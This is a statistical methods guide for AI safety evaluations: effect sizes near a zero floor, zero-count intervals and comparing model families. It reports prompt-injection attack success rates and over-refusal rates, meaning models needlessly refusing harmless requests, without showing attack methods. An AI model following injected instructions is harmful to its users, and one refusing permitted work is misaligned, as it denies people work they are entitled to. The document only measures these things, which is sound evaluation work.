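| Risk difference | 10 points | 1 point |
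| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's $h$ | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The risk difference suits decisions about harm, because multiplying it by the number of harmful requests gives the number of harmful replies prevented. Its reciprocal is the average number of harmful requests per harmful reply prevented, which is 10 for the larger gain and 100 for the smaller. Doctors call the equivalent figure the number needed to treat. According to *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)*, absolute measures are better for decisions because they take the underlying risk into account.

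The risk ratio suits claims about proportional change, and it may carry over better to other settings than the risk difference. A filter that blocks half of all otherwise successful attacks would lower one model's ASR from 20% to 10% and another's from 2% to 1%. The risk ratio is 0.5 for both models, but the risk difference is 10 points for the first and 1 point for the second. Training slides from Cochrane (2022), an organization that reviews medical evidence, describe the risk difference as more variable because it depends on the baseline risk. That conclusion comes from clinical trials and may not hold for AI models.

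The odds ratio is mainly useful for statistical modelling. Logistic regression, the standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, gives its results as odds ratios. They can take any positive value, so the regression never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare, but not when they are common. If a defence cuts an ASR from 90% to 45%, the risk ratio is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.09. A reader who confused the two would think the defence stopped 91% of successful attacks instead of half. Cochrane reports that this mistake is quite common in published studies.

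Cohen's $h$ is useful for planning a test. On its scale, the sampling error of a rate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the rate, so 80% power in a two-sided 5% test requires about $15.7/h^2$ separate items per model. For these two gains, this gives nearly the same sample sizes as the earlier formula. But an $h$ of 0.08 means little to someone deciding whether to release a model.

The choice of effect measure can change which of two defences looks better. If one cuts a model's ASR from 60% to 36% and another cuts a different model's from 4% to 2%, the first looks better by risk difference (24 points against 2) and odds ratio (0.38 against 0.49), but the second looks better by risk ratio (0.50 against 0.60). *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) shows that this can happen whenever researchers compare treatments indirectly, through separate comparison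 groups. If a report gives the ASR with and without each defence, readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Count failures, not successes

A fall in failures from 2% to 1% is also a rise in correct refusals from 98% to 99%. Counting correct refusals instead of failures only changes the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio, but it changes the risk ratio from 0.50 to 1.01. Cochrane recommends counting the less common outcome, which is failure near the floor.

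AI developers often publish the rate of the more common outcome. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests rises from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. This is a gain of only 1.5 points, but the failure rate fell by 55%, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

Ratios can also make a small change look large. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary, calls Opus 4.5's rate of refusing harmless but sensitive requests "importantly worse" at 0.23%, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is more than four times as high, but the difference is 18 extra refusals per 10,000 requests, and the commentary later calls the new rate acceptable.

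### Why Cohen's d misleads near zero

Researchers often describe a $d$ of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels are useless for yes-or-no results near the floor. If a model fails on 1% of requests and an update eliminates those failures, $d$ is only 0.14. When a model fails on less than about 2% of requests, even eliminating every failure is too small a change to count as a "small" effect.

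The value of $d$ also depends on how the tester groups the data. When the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, $d$ is 0.08 if each reply is a separate result. If the tester sends each request ten times and treats the ten-reply average as one result, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and $d$ rises to 0.26 for the same models (assuming that every request has the same failure probability).

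The same thing happens when each result is the failure rate of a whole model. An average fall of 2 points gives a $d$ of 1 if the standard deviation of the models' rates is 2 points, and 0.25 if it is 8. A laboratory could therefore raise its $d$ by leaving out unusual models. Cochrane warns that dividing by the standard deviation makes sense only if studies differ in their measurement scales and not in how much their participants really vary. Failure rates are already on a common scale, so dividing is unnecessary.

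### When a count is zero

If the old model fails on 4 of 200 requests and the new one on none, the risk ratio is zero, as though the new model could never fail. The other way round, the ratio is 4/0, which is undefined. The usual interval for a ratio has the same trouble. Testers calculate it on a log scale, where the standard error for $x_1$ failures in $n_1$ requests and $x_0$ in $n_0$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac1{x_1}-\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{x_0}-\frac1{n_0}},$$

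and $1/0$ has no value.

The usual fix, as Cochrane describes it, is to add ½ to each cell of the two-by-two table. The new model then has 0.5 failures in 201 requests and the old one has 4.5 in 201, which gives a ratio of 0.11 with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 2.05. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no failures to twice as many as before. The 0.11 also depends largely on the choice of ½, since adding 0.1 instead would give 0.02.

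Adding ½ works even worse when neither model fails. If one model refuses all of 100 requests and another refuses all of 1,000, adding ½ makes the first look about ten times as dangerous. No repair can work here because, as the documentation for the statistics package metafor explains, the likelihood is flat when neither group has any events, meaning that every odds ratio fits the data equally well. Cochrane says that such studies contribute no information about a risk ratio or odds ratio. They do contribute information about the risk difference, as the earlier example with 300 refusals from each model showed. Combining several safety tests using ratios would therefore discard every test on which both models did perfectly.

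For a single comparison with separate tests of equal size and rare failures, a tester can get an interval for the ratio of failure rates without inventing any data. The tester finds the Clopper-Pearson interval for the new model's share $s$ of all the failures, then converts each limit to $s/(1-s)$. If the new model has none of the four failures, the interval for its share is 0% to 60%, so the interval for the ratio is 0 to 1.5. If the new model has 3 failures and the old model has 12, the ratio is 0.25 and its interval is 0.05 to 0.93.

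The Peto method estimates an odds ratio from the difference between the observed number of failures and the number expected if both models failed at the same rate. It needs no added ½ when only one model has zero failures, and Cochrane finds it less biased and more powerful than other methods for combining studies of rare events. In a single small test, however, its interval can be too narrow. For 4 failures against none, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.95, which excludes 1, the value for no difference, although Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.12.

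Zero counts are now common in results for the strongest safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working. With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in one against Claude Opus 4.8. The Bonett-Price interval for this change runs from a worsening of 1.8 percentage points to an improvement of 3.4.

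### Ratios shrink over many attempts

If two models give harmful replies on 1% and 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply from the first model and an 87% chance from the second. The risk ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so the safer model's relative advantage looks smaller, but the risk difference grows from 1 percentage point to 23. After 500 attempts, both chances exceed 99% and neither measure shows much difference between the models. An attacker would still need an average of 100 attempts to get a harmful reply from the first model and 50 from the second, so the average number of attempts is a better measure when the attacker is persistent.

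Anthropic reports results per attempt and per scenario for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, a thirteenfold reduction. But the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, a 0.56% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 27 of them, so the successes against Opus 5 must have been concentrated in a few.

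In another prompt-injection test, one attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Over 15 attempts, the figures were 20.0% and 2.0%. The ratio of the two rates fell from about 15 to 10, while the difference rose from 2.9 to 18 percentage points. The ratio of 15 is uncertain because the published 0.2% is rounded. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the ratio between 12 and 21 before any allowance for sampling error.

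### Accuracy above chance

On a capability test, chance-corrected accuracy removes the part of the score that comes from guessing:

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer, on a share $k$ of the questions, or picks at random from all the options. Its accuracy is then $k+(1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the correction.

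The relative error reduction is the share of the old model's mistakes that the new model eliminates. If accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$, the reduction is $(a_1-a_0)/(1-a_0)$, which equals one minus the risk ratio for errors. The table compares two gains on four-option questions.

| | 40% to 55% | 85% to 92.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 20% to 40% | 80% to 90% |
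| Gain after correction | 20 points | 10 points |
| Relative error reduction | 25% | 50% |

The first gain is twice as large as the second in points but half as large in error reduction. Points are the better measure for a user who wants more right answers, but error reduction is more useful to someone who has to find and fix every mistake, because the second model's successor makes half as many mistakes as the second model.

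The correction does not change the relative error reduction, because it divides both error rates by the same 0.75. It also does not change which of two models scores higher on a given test. It helps mainly when tests have different numbers of options. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% after correction on two-option questions and 47% on four-option ones.

Both measures can mislead near a floor. On 1,000 questions, sampling error alone could easily raise accuracy from 26% to 28%, which would triple the corrected score from 1.3% to 4%. When accuracy is high, errors are rare, so the error reduction is estimated less precisely. If the old and new models each answered 200 separate questions, the 95% interval would be 10% to 72% for the 50% error reduction in the table and 9% to 38% for the 25% reduction. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when errors are rare. If they accounted for 5 percentage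 points of each error rate, the real error rate would have fallen from 10% to 2.5%, a reduction of 75% rather than 50%.

The assumption about guessing is often wrong. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, will score 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, as if the model could answer a third of the questions and guessed at random among all four options on the rest.

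When accuracy is below chance, the formula gives a negative share of known answers, which is impossible. The worst model on the "guest" and "medication" sentences scored 16.8% on a two-option test, which the formula would convert to −66%. The negative value is a sign that the model is systematically misled, so the correction's assumption has failed. Evaluators should then report the raw accuracy, because replacing the negative value with zero would make a misled model look like one that guesses.

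### Harmful replies and needless refusals

A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so its refusal failure rate is zero. A lower failure rate may therefore mean only that the model refuses more requests of every kind. To show that a model has got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, a developer also has to report its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

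*OPIUM* (2026) tested adding a "refusal vector" to the internal activations of a small Qwen model to make it refuse more. The model's failure rate on harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests it fully answered fell by almost as many points, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method did not reduce the share of harmless requests fully answered (61.3%), but it lowered the failure rate only to 27.5%.

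*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models gave unsafe replies to toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B look much alike on the first measure, with unsafe reply rates of 0.30% and 0.16%, but Llama refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Qwen only 0.8%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, giving unsafe replies to 11.7% of toxic prompts and refusing 40.7% of harmless ones.

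Across the 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate can tell us practically nothing about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong for 21 models, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similarly weak correlation of −0.10 across 72 models, but also found signs of a trade-off within families, where the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. These findings are compatible because some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which hides the trade-off when unrelated models are compared. An update to one model can still reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

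Results for the latest Claude models show how much the effect measure matters near zero. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 without a system prompt or the extra safeguards used in production. Opus 5 gave harmful replies to 3.66% of harmful requests, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8, and refused 0.09% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. In relative terms, harmful replies rose by 44% and needless refusals fell by 74%, which makes Opus 5 look better overall. In percentage points, harmful replies rose by 1.12 and needless refusals fell by 0.26. If a harmful reply is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, Opus 5 is the better choice only for a service that receives at least 430 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one.

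In a test of coding agents from the same report, Claude Sonnet 5 refused the highest share of malicious requests (92.4%, against 89.0% for Opus 5) but completed the lowest share of permitted ones (91.6%, against 99.8%). The test had only 61 prompts of each kind, so the gaps amount to about two malicious prompts and about five permitted ones.

The reverse problem affects updates meant to reduce needless refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026) describes a method that stops models from refusing harmless requests just because the user sounds upset. With one model, the rate of harmful replies rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. The rate quadrupled, but these figures would fit 1 and 4 failures out of 192 requests, in which case the interval for the ratio would run from 0.4 to about 200. The researchers rightly say that their results don't rule out the possibility that the method made the model less safe.

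They also found that some replies acknowledged the user's feelings without answering the question, which an over-refusal rate doesn't count. Counting useful answers is therefore better than counting refusals. For agents, *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) records for every run whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

The table matches common claims to measures and intervals. The first two assume that the report also gives both original rates.

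| Claim | Measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "The update will prevent this many harmful replies" | Risk difference, multiplied by the number of harmful requests | Newcombe or Miettinen-Nurminen for separate items, Bonett-Price for shared ones |
| "The update halves failures" | Risk ratio for failures | Log-scale interval, or the interval from shares of failures if they are few (both for separate items) |
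| "Failures depend on language, after allowing for the type of attack" | Odds ratio from logistic regression | The regression's interval, using a penalized version if any group has no failures |
| "The model resists a persistent attacker" | Share of goals reached within a stated number of attempts | Wilson for one model, Bonett-Price for two models with the same goals |
| "The model knows more than guessing would explain" | Chance-corrected accuracy | Wilson limits for accuracy, each put through the correction |
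| "The new model makes half as many mistakes" | Relative error reduction | One minus the limits for the ratio of error rates |
| "The model is safer and just as helpful" | Risk differences for refusal failures and for over-refusals | One interval for each, with the rise in over-refusals below a margin set in advance |

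## Compare model families

An evaluator needs enough prompts to tell whether one model fails less often than another, and also enough models to tell whether developer A's models fail less often than developer B's. The second claim is about model families, meaning groups of models that share a developer and much of their design, training data or parent weights. It should hold for family members that nobody has tested.

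Suppose an evaluator gives the same 500 harmful requests to four models from each of two families. In family A, three models never fail and the fourth fails on 60 requests, or 12%. In family B, each of the four models fails on five requests, or 1%.

Three of the four models in family A did better than every model in family B, but pooling the replies makes A look three times worse, with 60 failures in 2,000 (3%) against 20 in 2,000 (1%) for B. On the pooled counts, the usual test for two rates gives a $z$ of 4.5 and a p-value below one in 100,000.

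The pooled test treats the 4,000 replies as independent, although all of A's failures come from one model. If we instead treat each model as one observation, A's average of 3% has a standard deviation of 6 points and a standard error of 3 points. B's four rates are identical, so they add nothing to the standard error of the difference. The difference is 2 points ($t$ = 0.67, p = 0.55), with a 95% confidence interval from −7.5 to 11.5 points. Even a million requests per model would barely narrow this interval.

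### Averages, medians and shares

The choice of summary decides which family looks safer.

| Summary | Family A | Family B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 3% | 1% | B |
| Median failure rate | 0% | 1% | A |
| Share of models above 0.5% | 25% | 100% | A |

The average is the failure rate for someone who spreads requests evenly over a family's models. Arawjo prefers averages partly because medians hide extreme results. For example, A's median would still be zero if its fourth model failed on every request. But unlike the average of 3%, the median describes a typical member of the family.

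If the tolerance is 2% instead of 0.5%, 25% of A's models are still above it but none of B's are, so B looks safer. These shares are also based on observed failure rates, which can differ from the true rates. Five failures in 500 are not significantly more than 0.5% (p = 0.11), and 500 refusals with no failures are not quite enough to show that a rate is below 0.5% (p = 0.08).

The test also doesn't show that family B has no models as bad as family A's fourth. The 95% interval for the share of such models is 0.6% to 81% in family A, where one of four was that bad, and 0% to 60% in family B, where none of four was.

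### How small the p-value can get

A permutation test doesn't assume that failure rates follow a normal distribution. If the families don't differ, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. The evaluator therefore tries every way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed one.

There are 70 such divisions. One group always contains the model that fails on 12% of requests, so the averages always differ by at least 2 points. The observed difference is the smallest possible, so its p-value is 1. For both the medians and the shares above 0.5%, ten of the 70 divisions give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.14.

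The number of possible divisions limits how small the p-value can be. With three models against three, there are only 20 divisions. Even if all of A's models are worse than all of B's, that division and its mirror image give a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, which is too large for significance at the 5% level. Four models against four can reach that level, with a smallest two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. A single model would need at least 39 opponents to reach it, if the evaluator doubles the one-sided p-value.

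A t-test comparing three models with three others can give a much smaller p-value, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for failure rates near zero.

### Related models are not independent

Both tests assume that each model is an independent draw from its family. But developers make several models from one set of parent weights, reuse training data, and train small models on the outputs of a larger teacher model.

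Suppose model families A and B each consist of two parents and a light fine-tune of each, which barely changes the failure rate. Even if the families don't differ, both of A's parents will be worse than both of B's, or better than both, a third of the time. All four of A's models will then be worse than all four of B's, or better than all four, and the permutation test will give a p-value of 0.029. Its false positive rate is therefore 33% instead of 2.9%. If only the parents are counted, the test compares two models with two, and its p-value can't be below 0.33.

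Which ties between models reduce the effective number of models depends on the claim. If the claim is about family A, the traits that all of A's models share are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so only closer ties, such as a common parent, reduce that number. If the claim is about a training method or about open models in general, each family is a cluster, and the earlier formula for grouped questions applies to models. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, 20 models from four families are equivalent to about 6.7 independent ones, and adding more models from those families could not raise that number above eight.

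Correlation also makes the models look more consistent than independent ones would. The t-test uses the spread between models to estimate its error, so it underestimates the error twice over. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, describe a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for a similar problem, where researchers test a classifier repeatedly on overlapping parts of one dataset. For $n$ results with average $\bar x$, standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the corrected statistic is

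$$t=\frac{\bar x}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, correcting for a correlation of 0.1 among 100 results changes $t$ from about −12 to −3.5. For the six retrained models whose average gain had a $t$ of 1.7, a correlation of 0.3 between their changes would reduce $t$ to 0.9.

The estimate of the correlation has to come from outside the group, because if a shared teacher raises every model's failure rate by 2 points, the scores are the same as if such models typically failed 2 points more often.

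There is good evidence that models make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, as did having the same basic design. More accurate models agreed more, even after allowing for company and design.

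Models from different developers can be closely related. In a second dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) classifies models by their patterns of wrong answers, and an evaluator could use the same approach to look for unknown relationships. But agreement on wrong answers is not the correlation used in the formulas. Some wrong options mislead every model, and two models can make similar mistakes without having similar failure rates.

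Related errors also affect models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge from one of the two families could therefore bias the comparison.

The simplest precaution is to keep one model per parent model, much as the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis kept one per family, and to set the rule for choosing it before running the test.

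### When the tested models are the whole population

A fixed-effects analysis is enough when the conclusions don't need to generalize to other models. For example, a company choosing between two developers may care only about the four models that each one sells today, all of which it has tested.

The large $z$ in the example is then roughly right. Since every model received the same requests, the company should calculate the difference between the families' failure rates on each request, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those 500 differences. The average difference of 2 points is at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, regardless of which requests the models failed on.

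In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) simulated a social network of AI agents using four small models from different families, each with four topics and four random seeds. They treated each combination of model, topic and seed as one observation, because the thousands of individual posts are not independent. Agents that started on a designated side of the debate were 3.9 points less likely to stay there when they saw a feed of popular posts (p = 0.007).

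A Qwen model accounts for about 80% of the average effect across the four models. Its effect was 12.5 points, while the effect was exactly zero in a Gemma model and small in the other two. If the four models were treated as the sample, the p-value would be roughly 0.3. Usman and Williamson report each model separately, call the effect model-dependent, and say that their analysis doesn't support conclusions about a wider population.

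### A regression for families, models and prompts

A hierarchical logistic regression can handle both kinds of sampling at once. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a failure. If $p_{im}$ is the probability that model $m$ fails on prompt $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}}=\beta_0+\beta_1A_m+u_m+v_i+w_{im}.$$

Here $A_m$ is 1 for family A and 0 for family B, so $\beta_1$ is the family effect. The other terms are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. A model with a high $u_m$ fails more often than is typical of its family, and a prompt with a high $v_i$ draws more failures from every model. The interaction $w_{im}$ allows a prompt to be unusually effective against one model. Estimating it requires several replies per prompt, because a single failure could be due to chance. If a family shares a weakness, such as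 failing more often on requests in one language, the regression also needs an interaction between prompt and family.

The standard deviation of $u_m$, written $\sigma_u$, limits how small a difference between families the test can detect. If $\sigma_u$ is 1, four models per family give $\beta_1$ a standard error of at least $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$, or 0.71, however many prompts the evaluator uses. A significant result would then require a fourfold difference in the odds of failure if the evaluator knew $\sigma_u$ exactly, and a nearly sixfold difference if they estimated it from the eight models.

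The family effect compares the typical model in each family, not the families' average rates. If a family's median failure rate is 1% and $\sigma_u$ is 1.5, its average rate is 2.6%. Anyone who needs the average has to calculate it from the fitted regression.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method and free software for regressions of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian versions in which each group's estimate moves towards the average of similar groups, with the least certain estimates moving most. This "partial pooling" makes estimates from small samples less erratic and stops a large group from dominating the overall estimate. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% right on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions would give about 78%, while the paper's overall estimate is midway between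 the two scores.

They also tested several models on 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts at each. On most tasks, a model passed either all ten attempts or none, and a regression that assumed tasks of similar difficulty had the same success rate fit the data poorly. They therefore let each task have its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, as SABER does for prompts.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same software, found that ignoring such groupings can produce spurious differences between models.

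*HiBayES* recommends treating two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe near a floor. With a flat prior, a model that refuses all of 20 requests has a failure-rate interval from 0% to 13%, which contains the interval of a model that fails on 50 of 5,000. The first model could still fail ten times as often as the second. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference in failure rates and compare it with an equivalence margin.

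### A family with no failures

If none of family A's models fails, the best-fitting $\beta_1$ is minus infinity. Software typically stops at a large negative number with an enormous standard error and reports a p-value near 1. This can happen even when A has no failures in 2,000 replies and B has 20 in 2,000, although Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of about two in a million.

A weak prior solves this by making extreme values of the coefficients less plausible. But a prior that is weak for a benchmark may be strong for a safety test. Luettgau and colleagues often give the overall log-odds a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts most of the probability between 12% and 88%. That suits accuracies of 47% and 84%. For a single model with no failures in 500 requests, the most likely log-odds under the same prior would correspond to a failure rate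 of 0.9%, which is above the 0.6% upper limit from the rule of three. A prior with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2 would put most of the probability between about 0.04% and 48%, and lower the estimate to 0.13%.

The prior for the spread between models, $\sigma_u$, needs the same care. In Luettgau and colleagues' comparison of two models on four benchmarks, this prior puts 95% of the probability on values below 0.2. That would be far too narrow for a family in which one model fails on 12% of requests and the others never do. They recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would reveal both problems.

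Firth's penalty is the usual non-Bayesian way to keep the estimates finite. It adds a term to the likelihood, which in a simple comparison of two groups amounts to adding ½ to each count of failures and successes. If one group has 0 failures in 2,000 and the other has 20 in 2,000, the odds ratio becomes 0.024. Standard versions don't include random effects, so they leave out the variation between models.

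### Testing for differences between models

To check whether a family's models differ at all, an evaluator can test whether $\sigma_u^2$ is zero. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the regression fits when it allows for these differences. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and people usually compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

The chi-square distribution is wrong here because a variance can't be negative, so the null value is at the edge of the possible range. If the models are identical, their scores will vary less than expected about half the time, and the best-fitting variance and the statistic will then both be zero. The correct distribution is therefore half zeros and half chi-square, and the p-value is half the usual one. For example, a statistic of 3.2 gives a p-value of 0.037 instead of 0.074.

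The half-and-half mixture is only an approximation when there are few models. It is safer to simulate many datasets with no differences between models and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

A non-significant result is not a reason to drop $u_m$ from the regression. Family B's four identical counts give a variance of zero, but a test this small would usually miss true rates that varied between 0.7% and 1.3%. Without $u_m$, the analysis would again treat all the replies as independent.

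### Differences between benchmarks

Models can also differ in which benchmarks they do well on. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages and used a hierarchical regression to divide the variation in scores. On tests of understanding, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variation, and the interaction between model and benchmark for 14%. On reasoning tests, differences between models accounted for 13%, and the interaction for 46%.

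On those reasoning tests, models' overall abilities had a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the interaction between model and benchmark had one of about 12. A comparison of two families on one reasoning benchmark may therefore reflect the choice of benchmark more than the families' overall abilities. Averaging over four or five benchmarks would shrink the interaction to the size of the overall differences.

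Seven models are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. Even without other sources of error, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from seven models runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. Uppadhyay and colleagues also modelled accuracy directly instead of its log-odds, and they describe this choice as an approximation near the limits of the scale. Close to a floor, a regression on accuracy can predict impossible scores.

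### Which family gained more

A claim that new training helped family A more than family B describes an interaction, and whether it holds can depend on the scale used to measure the gains. Suppose A's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, and consider two possible results for B.

| | Failure rate | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 20% to 10% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Family B, smaller gain | 2% to 0.9% | 1.1 | 0.81 |
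| Family B, larger gain | 2% to 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.40 |

Measured in points, A gains far more in both cases. Measured in log-odds, the gains are equal in the first case and A gains less in the second. More data would not resolve this disagreement between the two scales.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology. He argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so researchers must specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. An evaluator who wants to know how many harmful replies the training prevented can compare percentage points directly, and by that measure A gained more. But claiming that the training "works better" on A requires a reason to prefer one scale.

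Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If A improves and B gets worse, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates will make the changes equal. The same is true if A falls from 5% to 1% and B from 4% to 2%, because A starts higher and ends lower. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call the other kind, where the lines on a graph don't cross, "removable". Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a quick check for designs with two groups and two conditions, which is that the smallest of the three effects (group, condition and interaction) is always uninterpretable. In both rows of the table, the smallest effect is the interaction.

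Floors alone can create such interactions. In the study by Uppadhyay and colleagues, models generally did better in languages with more text available online. On reasoning tests, this trend flattened among the less-resourced languages for two of the seven models. The researchers attribute the flattening to scores near the floor, so it isn't evidence that those two models are more equally capable across languages.

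In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) predicted that longer reasoning would hurt models on questions with deep uncertainty. To reduce the dependence on scale, Bogdan decided in advance that confirmation would require both a clear interaction in a hierarchical regression and an accuracy drop of more than 6 percentage points. The estimated drop was 17 points.

### Match the families on capability

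The effect in Bogdan's study was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models but absent or reversed in the two weakest of the seven. If one family had included only small models and the other only large ones, this pattern would have looked like a difference between developers.

Capability also affects scores on attack tests. Zong and colleagues found that agents which completed more of their users' tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. A family of weak models may have a low ASR simply because they can't carry out the attacker's instructions.

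The evaluator can choose models from each family with similar scores on capability tests, or add capability as a variable in the regression. The second method is reliable only if the families' capability ranges overlap. If every model in family A is weaker than every model in family B, the regression's estimate of how A's models would behave at B's level is an extrapolation.

Matching models on capability shows whether one developer's models are safer than another's when they are equally capable, but a customer choosing between two flagship models needs the unmatched comparison. If a developer's safety training makes its models less capable, matching will hide part of that loss.

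### Correct for many comparisons

Six families make 15 pairs. If none of them differ and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. Testing several attacks or languages raises that chance further.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the risk of any false positive. Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the $k$ smallest as significant.

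With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.045 and 0.20, four results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm suits a short list of claims where each must be reliable on its own, while Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding differences to follow up.

A hierarchical regression doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate, although Luettgau and colleagues argue that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling helps by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but it pulls them too little if the prior is too wide.

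The list of tests should be fixed before the results are known. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, registered 45 tests of how an answer format affects bias and applied the Holm correction separately to each model's tests. Eleven tests were significant, but only one effect was larger than the minimum size Jhang had declared meaningful. Because each correction covered only one model, the chance of at least one false positive in the study was higher than 5%. With five models, it could be as high as 23% if the sets of tests were independent.

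Correcting for multiple comparisons also means a permutation test needs more models. A test of four models against four can't give a p-value below 0.029, which is too large even for two comparisons under Bonferroni or Holm. With five models per family, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for comparing every pair among three families. Comparing every pair among six families would take six models from each.
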